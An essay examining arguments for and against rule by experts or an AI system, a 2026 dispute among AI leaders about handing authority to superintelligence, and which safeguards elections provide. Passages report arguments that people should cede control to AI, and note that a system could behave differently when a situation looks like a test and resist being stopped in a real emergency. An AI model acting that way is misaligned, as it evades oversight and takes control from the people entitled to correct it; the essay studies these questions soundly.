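The usual objection to unelected authorities, from city governments to AI companies, is that they don't have to do what the public wants. Supporters of *epistocracy*, or rule by those judged most likely to decide correctly, answer that a government often shouldn't do what the public wants. If voters misunderstand trade or disease, policies that follow their wishes will harm people, including many of the voters. If an AI system could make better decisions than any person or electorate, the same reasoning suggests that it should rule.

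### The argument from competence

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, and they deny that anybody can teach it. They call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, after an education that would last until they were fifty.

John Stuart Mill wanted most adults to vote, women included, but he wanted some to have more votes than others. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859) he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or a doctor. He thought the educated should never have enough votes to overrule everyone else for their own benefit. If a town had 1,000 unskilled labourers with one vote each and 100 professionals with six each, the labourers would still win by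 1,000 to 600. With 200 professionals the labourers would lose, and Mill would have had to reduce the extra votes.

The argument has three steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever most people think of them.
2. Some people are more likely than others to find the better decisions.
3. Those people should have more political power than everyone else.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent government, and that an ignorant or irrational electorate violates it. He compares voters to jurors. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant, she could fairly complain that she had a right to a competent jury. Brennan thinks voters are in the same position as jurors, because their decisions can deprive other people of money, liberty or even life, and the losers can't opt out. Evidence that voters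 punish leaders for droughts, which leaders can't control, supports his case.

Some critics doubt that politics has correct answers that a machine could find. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, objects to the assumption, shared by enthusiasts and alarmists, that AI could take charge of politics if it had better data or more computing power. An AI system might predict that a lower speed limit would save 30 lives a year and add four minutes a day to each driver's travel. It could not determine from traffic data alone whether saving those lives justifies the extra travel time. But this doesn't completely defeat the argument for epistocracy, because some decisions are bad by almost anyone's standards. Vandamme (2019), in *What’s Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, proposes two modest tests of a good decision. Its means should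 suit its ends, whatever those are, and it should not arbitrarily favour some people over others.

### Correcting votes for ignorance

Brennan discusses several ways of giving informed people more power. A country could restrict voting to people who pass a test, or could give them extra votes, as Mill wanted. It could hold a lottery in which, say, 20,000 citizens win the right to vote, provided they first take a course on the issues. Or it could let everyone vote and then correct the result for ignorance. Voters would take a quiz on basic political facts and give details such as their age and income. Statisticians would then estimate how the whole electorate would have voted if everybody had passed.

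Suppose a town of 1,000 voters is deciding whether to build a flood barrier and pay for it with a tax on property.

| Voters | Number | Support the barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants who pass the quiz | 100 | 70% |
| Tenants who fail | 500 | 40% |
| Homeowners who pass | 300 | 40% |
| Homeowners who fail | 100 | 20% |

If everyone's vote counts, the barrier gets 410 votes and fails. If only people who pass the quiz can vote, it gets 190 of 400 votes and fails again, because three-quarters of those who pass are homeowners. The correction counts all 600 tenants as voting like the 100 who passed, and all 400 homeowners as voting like the 300 who passed. That gives 420 votes from tenants and 160 from homeowners, 580 in all, so the town builds the barrier.

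The correction could easily be wrong. Perhaps the tenants who passed the quiz also live nearer the river, and support the barrier for that reason. An AI model could make the correction for each resident separately, using far more detail than age and income. But most residents never form the opinion it would be predicting, so nobody could check the predictions for them. The town could at least test the model on people in a deliberative poll, who study the issue before answering.

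Of the town's 1,000 voters, 590 opposed the barrier and will get it anyway. The correction is still the most responsive of Brennan's schemes, because it starts from what people want. By contrast, a ruler who was sure the barrier was right would build it even if every informed resident opposed it.

Vandamme considers another of Brennan's ideas, an epistocratic council, the most serious rival to ordinary elections. Anybody could join the council by passing a hard exam, and it could veto laws. All citizens would have an equal vote on which skills the exam should test. Candidates wouldn't need to raise money or charm anyone. Voters might also find it easier to say what expertise is than to recognise an expert on television. But council members would not answer to the public for the laws they blocked.

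### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others but denies that this gives them a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient needs surgery, but she can't operate without the patient's consent. Estlund thinks a political system must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise.

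Brennan answers that somebody will be boss in any case. A patient who refuses surgery mainly harms himself, while a majority that chooses a disastrous policy imposes it on everybody. Brennan claims that incompetence takes authority away from those who lack knowledge, just as it would disqualify the bad jury, but not that knowledge gives experts authority. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that majorities need no justification for their power, but it does less to show who should have power instead.

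An AI ruler would face Estlund's question too, since skill gives a machine no more right to command than it gives a doctor. People might accept an AI's rule more readily than a human expert's. No reasonable person doubts that computers play better chess than people, and perhaps people will one day agree as readily about which AI governs best. But the rules of chess determine who won, whereas people can disagree about what counts as governing well. If an AI closed a town's hospital to pay for vaccines elsewhere, residents who put more weight on local care could reasonably doubt its judgment.

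Estlund also argues that any test of competence may have hidden biases. In the flood example, homeowners pass the quiz more than four times as often as tenants. The town could correct for this by giving tenants extra weight, but only because it knows who owns a home. People who pass tests may also share faults that nobody has thought to measure, and the harm from those faults could outweigh the benefit of their knowledge. Vandamme adds that selecting people by knowledge tends to exclude those who are already disadvantaged.

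An AI system has no income or home to protect, but somebody has to decide which AI is wisest. Suppose a government compares two systems on 1,000 past policy questions and has economists mark the answers. It will choose the system that agrees with economists more often, and so will adopt any blind spot they share. The text AI systems learn from also favours some groups over others. Lechterman imagines that a clever enough system would correct for this, because it would have read criticism of bias as well as biased text. That may be so, but people would struggle to tell whether it had succeeded.

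*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group. This is convincing for objections about unequal treatment, because no citizen would lose the vote while others kept it. It is harder to see how AI rule avoids the objection that a ruler needs a right to rule.

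### Could voters outperform the machine?

Some defenders of democracy reply that large groups of ordinary people decide better than experts. Their best-known argument uses the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and decides independently. In a group of 101 voters, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of 1,001, about 99.9 per cent of the time. An AI that was right 95 per cent of the time would do worse than the larger group.

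But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, the larger group will almost always be wrong. Voters who get their news from the same few places also don't decide independently, so 1,001 of them may be little better than a handful. Vandamme cites work by Goodin and Spiekermann showing that the theorem holds under weaker conditions, but he thinks it is extremely hard to know whether average voters do better than chance.

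Hélène Landemore relies instead on variety in how people think. People who approach a problem in different ways often solve it better together than a group of similar experts would, and nobody can predict which way of thinking the next problem will need. Her critics point out that this is a reason to include many people, but not necessarily everyone. Her argument may also count against government by a single AI model, since a thousand copies would presumably make many of the same mistakes, although a government could use several different models.

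Vandamme's own argument is about fairness. He assumes that rulers are morally imperfect and can't be trusted to stay impartial. He argues that giving everyone an equal vote and making rulers answer to all voters reduces the danger that rulers will favour people like themselves. He concedes that taking the vote from one person, or a very few, might not make decisions worse. An AI with no friends or class to favour would weaken his argument further, as long as nobody could use it for their own ends.

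Lechterman argues that people who value democracy only for its results would have to regard handing power to an AI as a moral obligation if it could reliably do better at protecting rights, keeping the peace and giving people what they want.

### Equality and self-rule

Many philosophers think democracy has a value apart from its results. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people see the world from their own position and tend to confuse their interests with everyone's, which is partly why they disagree about justice. In his view, giving each person an equal say treats them as equals in a way that all of them can recognise, even when they dislike the outcome.

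Niko Kolodny is more concerned with hierarchy. In *Rule Over None* (2014), he argues that if some people's decisions bind others who have less opportunity to influence them, the first group stands above the second, even if it treats them well. On this view, the unelected governor who keeps bus fares low because residents want her to is still their superior.

Lechterman doubts that this objection defeats algocracy, in which an AI governs by its own judgment. The AI would not be a person, and it would not live among its subjects or expect privileges from them as a king does. Obeying it therefore need not make anyone socially inferior to anyone else, since all the humans would be equally powerless.

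His doubt depends on nobody controlling the AI. If fifty engineers could retrain the system, they would have a power over their neighbours that no vote could check, and Kolodny's objection would apply to them. A country could avoid that by making the system impossible to change. But then nobody could correct it if it turned out to be wrong about justice, which is a very large risk to take for the sake of equality.

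Another defence of democracy is that people should live under rules they make themselves. Otherwise, even good laws might not feel like their own. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* makes the related point that democracy is a process of collective decision in which citizens act and are accountable for what they do. If a machine decided for them, even by correctly identifying their judgments, citizens would no longer be acting or accountable in this way.

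An obvious objection is that a single voter among 50 million hardly makes the laws, and that those who lose a vote must live under rules they opposed. The usual reply is that citizens make laws together, as members of an orchestra perform a symphony none of them could play alone. But Lechterman finds it unclear how much weight this deserves. Many people might give up their small part in making the laws if an AI ruler would greatly reduce injustice.

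### A people's own record

Donahue offers a different reason to keep democracy. His *collective moral achievement objection* is that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means the people as a whole, not its individual members.

Imagine two countries that end child labour. In one, campaigners spend twenty years persuading their fellow citizens, who then elect a government that bans it and accept the higher prices that follow. In the other, an AI ruler works out that child labour is wrong and forbids it on its first day. Children in both countries go to school, but only the first country's citizens have done something together that they can be proud of.

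This objection doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes or treating anyone as inferior, so making the AI wiser would not answer it. It also counts against some highly responsive governments. If the second country's AI had banned child labour because it detected that most people wanted a ban, they would deserve some credit for wanting it, but they still would not have made the decision or accepted responsibility for it.

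Children worked in the first country for twenty years before its achievement, while adults argued, and it seems wrong to expect those children to suffer for other people's moral record. A people can also build up a record of moral failure, as many democracies have. And citizens under an AI ruler could still achieve things together through charities or campaigns. Donahue's objection looks weakest when lives depend on a quick and correct decision, and strongest where delay does little harm, such as in deciding how a country should commemorate a war or share out a new source of wealth.

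### Rule without understanding

Lechterman's thought experiment assumes that nobody would doubt the AI's intellectual superiority. In practice, people would have to judge the AI by its reasons or its results. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions because it limits people's ability to take part in and understand them. He modelled his argument on Estlund's discussion of epistocracy. The better an algorithm becomes at finding good answers, the stronger the case for deferring to it, even as people lose the ability to follow what it does.

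Suppose an AI refuses a town a new hospital and, when residents ask why, says that the population is falling. That may be true, but it may not be what determined the decision, which came from a calculation over billions of numbers. Today's systems can give much better explanations than those of 2016 could, but these explanations can be fluent without being accurate.

Nobody can look inside a minister's head either, but people have long experience of human motives. They can ask who paid for the minister's campaign, and can dismiss her if her story doesn't hold up. With an AI ruler, they would have to rely more on its record. This might be reasonable for traffic or hospital waiting times, where results appear within months, but it would be a poor basis for trust on pensions or climate policy, where a mistake might take decades to show.

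Danaher considers two responses. A society could resist by keeping algorithms out of important decisions, which would mean giving up their benefits. Or it could accommodate them, for example by having people review what they propose or by improving people's own abilities. He thinks neither is likely to succeed without sacrificing other things people value. His pessimism about review seems justified if the AI is much wiser, because a reviewer who can't follow the reasoning behind a proposal has little choice but to accept it on trust or reject it.

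### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies discussed these questions publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, which far surpass human intelligence. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars. They argued that people should drive less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone.

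This is the argument from competence again, but competence is easier to judge in driving than in government. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so we can judge an AI driver by how often it crashes, but people don't agree on a similar measure for governments.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he spoke of wanting to hand decisions to AI where people's lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people, though he added that these judgments could be derived from human values. He has also said that people will often want "to stay in charge", even though this would make some decisions worse.

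Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He compared it to autocracy, according to Castro, but treated automating particular tasks as a separate matter. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, but thought it "clearly desirable in many cases" and likely to save many lives.

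The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report. Most of those remarks fit his distinction, because a machine can take over a safety-critical task without governing anyone. The remark about distributing resources fits less well, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered it as a possibility rather than a plan.

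The distinction between governing and performing tasks is sensible but may be hard to maintain. Suppose a city lets AI forecast its revenue, draft the budget, choose contractors, and then judge whether they did well. Each is a task, and the council could keep the formal right to overrule the AI on any of them. If it never does, the AI is governing the city in most of the ways that affect residents. Whether people still set the goal and can take the job back may be a better test than the size of the task.

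Other executives rejected the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a cure for cancer in return for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". In an interview on 18 November, he said control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He called handing it over a "terrible idea", the same phrase Amodei used a week later.

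So the two men agree on the main question. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without making their products any different, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him. These companies all sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and all have a commercial reason to reassure the public. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a system seemed wiser than its makers.

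Amodei has also argued that AI will favour democracy. Brock (2026), in *The Post-Ideological Pose*, quotes an essay in which he wrote that the AI age could lead to the conclusion that democracy is "the only viable form of government". Brock objects that facts about technology can't settle how people ought to live together. If Amodei were wrong about what is viable, the case for democracy would have to rest on something else, such as equality or self-rule.

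Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks AI rule could come about without anyone being persuaded that it is right. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he despises this consensus. He argued that its supporters had overestimated how quickly AI would displace people, since they would have predicted that far fewer people would still have jobs. But he admitted that he might be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people. He published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website on 18 November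 as his own opinion, not necessarily the company's.

Ball also warns that keeping elections may not be enough. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he argues that governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and had to bargain with them to stay in power. If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produced the revenue, people could still vote but lose most of their power. This concern differs from that of Estlund and Christiano, who ask whether citizens should keep an equal vote.

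On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, as a way to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. If the plan worked, it would weaken the second step of the argument for AI rule, because no AI would know so much better than people that they couldn't judge its advice.

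But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that don't. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't explain how, so for now the companies decide.

### Would people accept an AI ruler?

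In 2018 a chatbot called Alisa was put forward to challenge Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and developers in New Zealand built another, SAM, to seek office, but neither won. Lechterman thinks the people behind such systems underestimate a politician's job, which includes managing staff and sitting on committees. He was criticizing simple chatbots, and AI agents have since become much more capable.

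Surveys suggest more enthusiasm than those campaigns did, but the answers depend on the question. In 2019 IE University found that about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Its 2021 survey asked instead about giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm, and about half of Europeans approved. This doesn't show that support doubled, because a few seats in a parliament carry much less power than running a country. Some respondents may also have approved because they thought poorly of politicians. Chinese respondents were keener still, but they could not vote out their national leaders, so they would not have been giving up that power.

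Both surveys came before ChatGPT, when few people had talked with a capable AI. Castro reports that more recent polling has found broad support for greater oversight of AI. This polling doesn't directly measure whether people would let AI govern, but it gives little sign that they want AI to govern unsupervised.

In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, or by the two together. Participants thought the politicians alone gave citizens the most opportunity to take part. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to consider AI illegitimate as the sole decision-maker.

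The participants were judging a description. People who had lived under a competent AI for ten years might answer differently, but they might also have forgotten how to manage without it. Even a large majority in favour would not meet Estlund's standard, which requires that the arrangement be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. People who voted no would also have to obey the AI, and so would children too young to vote when the country handed over power.

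## Which safeguards go when elections go, and can they be replaced?

People who accept an unelected government, perhaps one in which an AI system makes most of the decisions, give up several protections that elections provide, even if the government does what they want for years. They might not miss these protections until something goes wrong. Other institutions can provide some of the same protection, but only if somebody with enough power is willing to enforce it.

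### Removing rulers without violence

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Przeworski argues that elections would be worth having merely because they let people change their rulers without bloodshed, even if they didn't produce wise or representative government. To illustrate this, he imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin.

Suppose two parties divide 10 units of public money each term. The party in office takes 7 and the other gets 3. A fair coin decides who governs next, so each party averages 5 a term in the long run. A war between them would destroy 4 units a term for good, and each party would have an even chance of taking the remaining 6, for an average of 3. The party that loses the toss does better by accepting 3 now and expecting 5 a term later than by fighting for an average of 3. The winner also does better by allowing another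 toss when its term ends than by refusing and starting a war. But if the party in office always won the toss, the other party would get 3 a term forever and would have nothing to lose by fighting.

This country is peaceful even though its politicians gain nothing by pleasing voters. Peaceful removal is therefore a separate benefit from responsiveness, and a government could follow public opinion closely without being peacefully removable.

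Przeworski asks why the parties wouldn't sign a contract that gave one of them permanent power and the other a guaranteed share. He answers that no contract can cover every situation. The party in power would decide the cases that nobody foresaw, and could use those decisions to weaken its rival until the rival could no longer defend its share. AI might help the parties write a contract with a million clauses, but somebody would still have to decide which clause applied.

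Real elections also give both sides information that a coin toss can't. Votes show roughly how many people would support each side in a fight, so the losers know rebellion is risky and the winners know they would meet resistance if they took too much. Dictators need secret police to find this out. A ruler with AI surveillance might learn how many opponents he has, but his opponents would not, and they would need to know their numbers to stand up to him together.

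Elections don't always keep the peace. Przeworski (2024), in *Democracy*, counts 555 elections and 320 coups through which power has changed hands since the Second World War. In the 1990s he and his colleagues calculated that a democracy with annual income per person below $1,000 would last about eight years on average, while none with an income above $6,055 had ever fallen. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. The coin example suggests why, since people who never expect to win have less reason to accept defeat.

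An unelected government could let citizens recall it by petition and vote. This would preserve much of the safeguard, because a recall is an election held when enough people ask for it. But signing a recall petition can be dangerous. In 2004 the Venezuelan government gave its officials a list of several million people who had signed petitions to recall President Hugo Chávez. The economists Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and Rodríguez (2011) found that the signers' earnings then fell by about 5 per cent. In 2016 the electoral authorities suspended a petition to recall his successor, Nicolás Maduro, before it could lead to a vote.

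A constitution could also limit how long a government stays in power. The one Chile's military rulers adopted in 1980 required a plebiscite eight years later on whether their candidate should stay in power. The candidate, General Augusto Pinochet, lost by 56 per cent to 44. He wanted emergency powers that night, but the other commanders in the junta refused, and the head of the air force told reporters that the opposition had won. The limit held because these commanders had forces of their own and were willing to enforce it. China's constitution limited the president to two terms until March 2018, when the National People's Congress removed the limit by 2,958 votes to 2.

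Engineers could program an AI system to stop on an expiry date unless citizens voted to renew it. But if the system paid pensions and kept hospitals supplied, stopping it would hurt the people the expiry date was supposed to protect, and they might renew it however badly it governed. The threat of stopping it is credible only if the country keeps a replacement ready, such as a rival system or officials who still know how to do the work.

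The country would also need to decide who can stop the system in an emergency. It could require any five of nine designated people to agree. That would protect against one or two corrupt members, but not against a ruler who had appointed all nine. And since some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test, a system that stopped in every drill might still resist being stopped in a real emergency.

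### A promise that outlasts the crisis

Rulers facing unrest have good reason to promise reform, but much less reason to keep the promise once the unrest ends. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that Europe's elites gave poor people the vote in the nineteenth century because poor people would not have believed a lesser promise.

In a simplified version of their model, poor people normally get 10 a year. In some years they can overthrow the rich, which would destroy part of the country's wealth but leave the poor with 14 a year from then on. If the rich paid the most they can in taxes, the poor would get 15.

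Suppose the poor can revolt only about one year in twenty. If the rich promise to share their wealth, the poor would get 15 this year but an average of only 10.25 a year afterwards, because the rich will stop paying whenever the danger passes. The poor would do better to revolt, which would give them 14 a year. If they get the vote instead, they can set the taxes themselves and get 15 every year, which is more than they would get by revolting.

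Now suppose people can revolt in nine years out of ten. The promise is then worth 15 this year and 14.5 on average afterwards, so the rich can stay in power by paying in the years when people can revolt. People who can threaten their rulers nearly all the time may therefore get what they want without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. South Korea's government redistributed half the country's farmland when it feared a communist revolution, decades before the country became a democracy.

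Britain fits the other case. The Reform Act of 1832 followed years of riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The act gave the vote to only 813,000 people out of about 24 million. The next extension, in 1867, came a year after riots in Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from about 8 per cent of national product to 19 per cent by 1927, although the First World War must account for some of the rise.

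Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in extending the vote to women. They issued a correction to the article in 2018, but the problem of commitment has remained central to their work. In its account of the research behind their Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) used this problem to explain why harmful institutions persist.

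The rich can sometimes take the vote back after granting it, although the model assumes they can't. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. The vote is a better guarantee than a promise because it gives people regular occasions to organise and defend it, but they still have to be able to do so.

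A written constitution is the usual substitute. It could require, for example, that taxes follow the result of an annual survey. But China's constitution limited presidential terms until 2018, when the legislature removed the limit. The president it restrained led the party that controlled the legislature. A constitution restrains a ruler only if judges will rule against him and soldiers and officials will obey the judges.

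AI might make a stronger promise possible. Suppose the rich in the example handed tax collection to an AI system that brought the poor up to 15 every year, and the rich then destroyed every means of changing it. The system would keep paying after the crowds had gone home. If the poor believed this, they would have no reason to revolt, even without the vote. But they would also have to believe that nobody had kept a way to change the system, and that the rich would never cut off its electricity or feed it false figures about their incomes. Independent engineers could inspect the software, but that wouldn't stop the rich from cutting the power or falsifying the figures later.

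A payment is also easier to lock in than responsiveness. Nobody knows what people will want in thirty years, so a system meant to follow their wishes would have to keep learning them, and somebody would have to correct it when it got them wrong. A ruler who can make those corrections can also stop the system from following people's wishes. If citizens make the corrections by majority vote, they have elections again in another form.

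### Opponents and newspapers that expose failure

Governments make mistakes that they would rather not admit. Opposition parties gain votes in elections by exposing these mistakes, and newspapers report them to voters. According to *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999), one result is that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. India's last famine under British rule was in 1943, four years before independence. In China, famine killed nearly 30 million people between 1958 and 1961 while the government continued the policies that caused it.

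Part of China's problem was bad information, since local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. AI that measured crops from satellite images would make such lies much harder today. But China's leaders heard the truth as well. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a letter to Mao Zedong, and Mao dismissed him. The famine went on for two more years. Better information would have saved lives only if somebody had been able to use it against Mao.

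Sen's rule may have exceptions, depending on what counts as a famine. Critics point to Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all of which had elected governments. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* also counts a famine in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the 1970s, whereas Sen treats India's response to the drought of 1973 as a success. To explain Bihar, the World Peace Foundation draws on *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007), which argues that a government trying to maximise its support may have good political reasons to do nothing. The people starving in Bihar were relatively few and had little political influence. Elections therefore give less protection to people whose suffering would lose the government few votes.

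In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess compared India's 16 largest states from 1958 to 1992. All the states ran schemes to distribute food and to help victims of floods and droughts, but newspaper circulation varied. When food production fell by 10 per cent, a state with typical circulation distributed 1 per cent more food. A state with higher circulation than three-quarters of the sample distributed 2.28 per cent more.

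Newspapers in regional languages accounted for this effect, while those in English and Hindi made no clear difference. This may be because regional papers reported more on state governments and more of the people at risk could read them. States also responded more strongly to crop losses where turnout was higher and the parties were more evenly matched. They distributed about 15 per cent more food in election years and the years before them, which suggests that officials were thinking about votes as well as hunger.

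Richer states were no more active in either kind of relief. This suggests that AI may not make governments more responsive just by making them more capable, since a state can have the money and staff to help and still lack a reason to. Besley and Burgess show that newspapers make elected governments more responsive, but because every state in the study held elections, they can't show what the same newspapers would achieve under a government that nobody could vote out.

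Some unelected governments do well without these safeguards. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used data on more than 180 countries and other political units since 1789 and found that economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. According to Knutsen, economies tend to grow faster under single-party governments than under those built around one person. Someone who had to live under an unelected government without knowing which one would therefore be taking a large gamble. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year is 1.8 times as large after twenty years. With an even chance of 6 per cent growth or none, the average rate is the same, but the economy ends up either 3.2 times as large or no larger.

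In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) suggest why some autocracies succeed. Every leader depends on some group to stay in power, such as a party's senior members. If the group can replace the leader without losing its own position, it is freer to dismiss one who governs badly. Besley and Kudamatsu found that leaders change more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. Such a group can do some of what elections do, but it protects the public only when it wants what the public wants. In 1959, China's senior leaders could have supported Peng but sided with Mao.

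### Audits and the right to object

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them, even if the person with that power treats them kindly. He thinks elections alone can't achieve this, because a majority can dominate a minority. Citizens must also be able to contest decisions, which requires a government that gives reasons they can challenge, a way to object, and a forum that will hear the objection fairly.

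Pettit wants people to be able to contest government decisions as well as vote, but contestation is also the most promising way to make an unelected government answerable. Such a government could publish its reasons and let people challenge them, and AI could help someone without a lawyer write a good complaint. Beijing's hotline already lets residents complain, but they have no forum that could rule against the Party leadership. AI can't supply one, because a ruling needs people who will carry it out.

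AI could make audits much more thorough. Suppose a city signs 100,000 contracts a year and 20 of them are corrupt. Auditors who check 500 at random will most likely find none. Software that reads them all and recognises 90 per cent of the corrupt ones would find 18. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest contracts, the auditors would have a manageable list of about 1,020 to check by hand. But if they report only to the mayor, they will catch only the officials who steal without his approval.

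### AI in government agencies

In 2026 Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued that AI could help the unelected agencies inside an elected government gather information and reason better, and could make them easier for outsiders to understand. The economist James Broughel (2026) replied in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that agencies' main problem is their incentives. An agency that has already decided what to do could use AI to write a longer and more convincing justification.

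Much of the argument concerns the rules American agencies write, such as product safety standards. An agency must publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores a significant comment. This can make unelected officials responsive. When the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, surveyed 52 offices, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. But large companies have long dominated the process, partly because they can afford to overwhelm an agency with technical material.

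Broughel fears that AI will make comments worthless. Suppose an agency receives 100 comments on a standard for ladders, and 80 of them come from people who know the subject, since few others would pay a lawyer $20,000 to write one. Then AI lets another 10,000 people who don't know the subject send equally polished comments for almost nothing. An official who picks a comment at random now has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding an informed one. She will probably start ignoring the comments, and the experts will stop writing them. Agencies had this problem even before AI could write well. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 decision about internet regulation were fake.

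In a note published with Broughel's article, Caputo agrees that greater capability may not bring more accountability and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could create better incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to check agencies' decisions. An official has less to gain from inventing reasons if she expects a judge to use AI to compare them with every document in the file.

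The evidence from India supports Broughel's view that incentives matter, since richer states did no more than poorer ones. Caputo's answer is still good for a country with elections, because members of Congress from the opposing party would want to catch an agency in a lie. Without elections, the ruler could choose the legislators and judges who check the agency, and could decide whether the public sees the files.

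### Central banks and courts

Appointed central bankers and judges often work well inside democracies, but they rely on other institutions to tell them what to do, to obey them and to leave them alone. Their success therefore doesn't show that a whole government could work the same way.

The Bank of England, for example, sets interest rates, but elected ministers set the inflation target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor has to write an open letter explaining why. Parliament could end the bank's independence by passing an ordinary law. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. So elections don't guarantee a central bank's independence, but voters can at least punish a government that ends it and damages the economy as a result.

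Courts are in a weaker position because they have no soldiers or money of their own, so it is somewhat puzzling that powerful politicians obey them. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg suggests in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that politicians accept strong courts as insurance. A party that may lose the next election wants judges who will protect it when its opponents are in power. If he is right, independent courts depend partly on the same alternation in power as Przeworski's coin, since a ruler who never expects to leave office doesn't need that protection.

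Unelected rulers sometimes tolerate independent courts for other reasons, such as reassuring investors that their property is safe. Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court struck down electoral laws in 1987 and 1990, and the government dissolved parliament both times. But after the court became too troublesome for the government, President Hosni Mubarak appointed a chief justice from outside the court in 2001, and more new judges followed. Investors who insist that a court protect their property may not care whether it also protects protesters.

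### An equal chance instead of an equal vote

Each adult has one vote, which gives politicians some reason to care about people who have nothing else to offer them. There is unusually clear evidence of this from Brazil, where until the 1990s voters had to write on a paper ballot, and many people who read poorly spoiled theirs by mistake. In 1998 the larger municipalities, but not the smaller ones, began using electronic machines that displayed the candidates' photographs. Thomas Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, found that the machines greatly reduced the number of wasted votes, mostly among less educated people. Once these people's votes counted, state governments spent more on health care, even though people's needs had not changed, and fewer babies of less educated mothers had a low birth weight.

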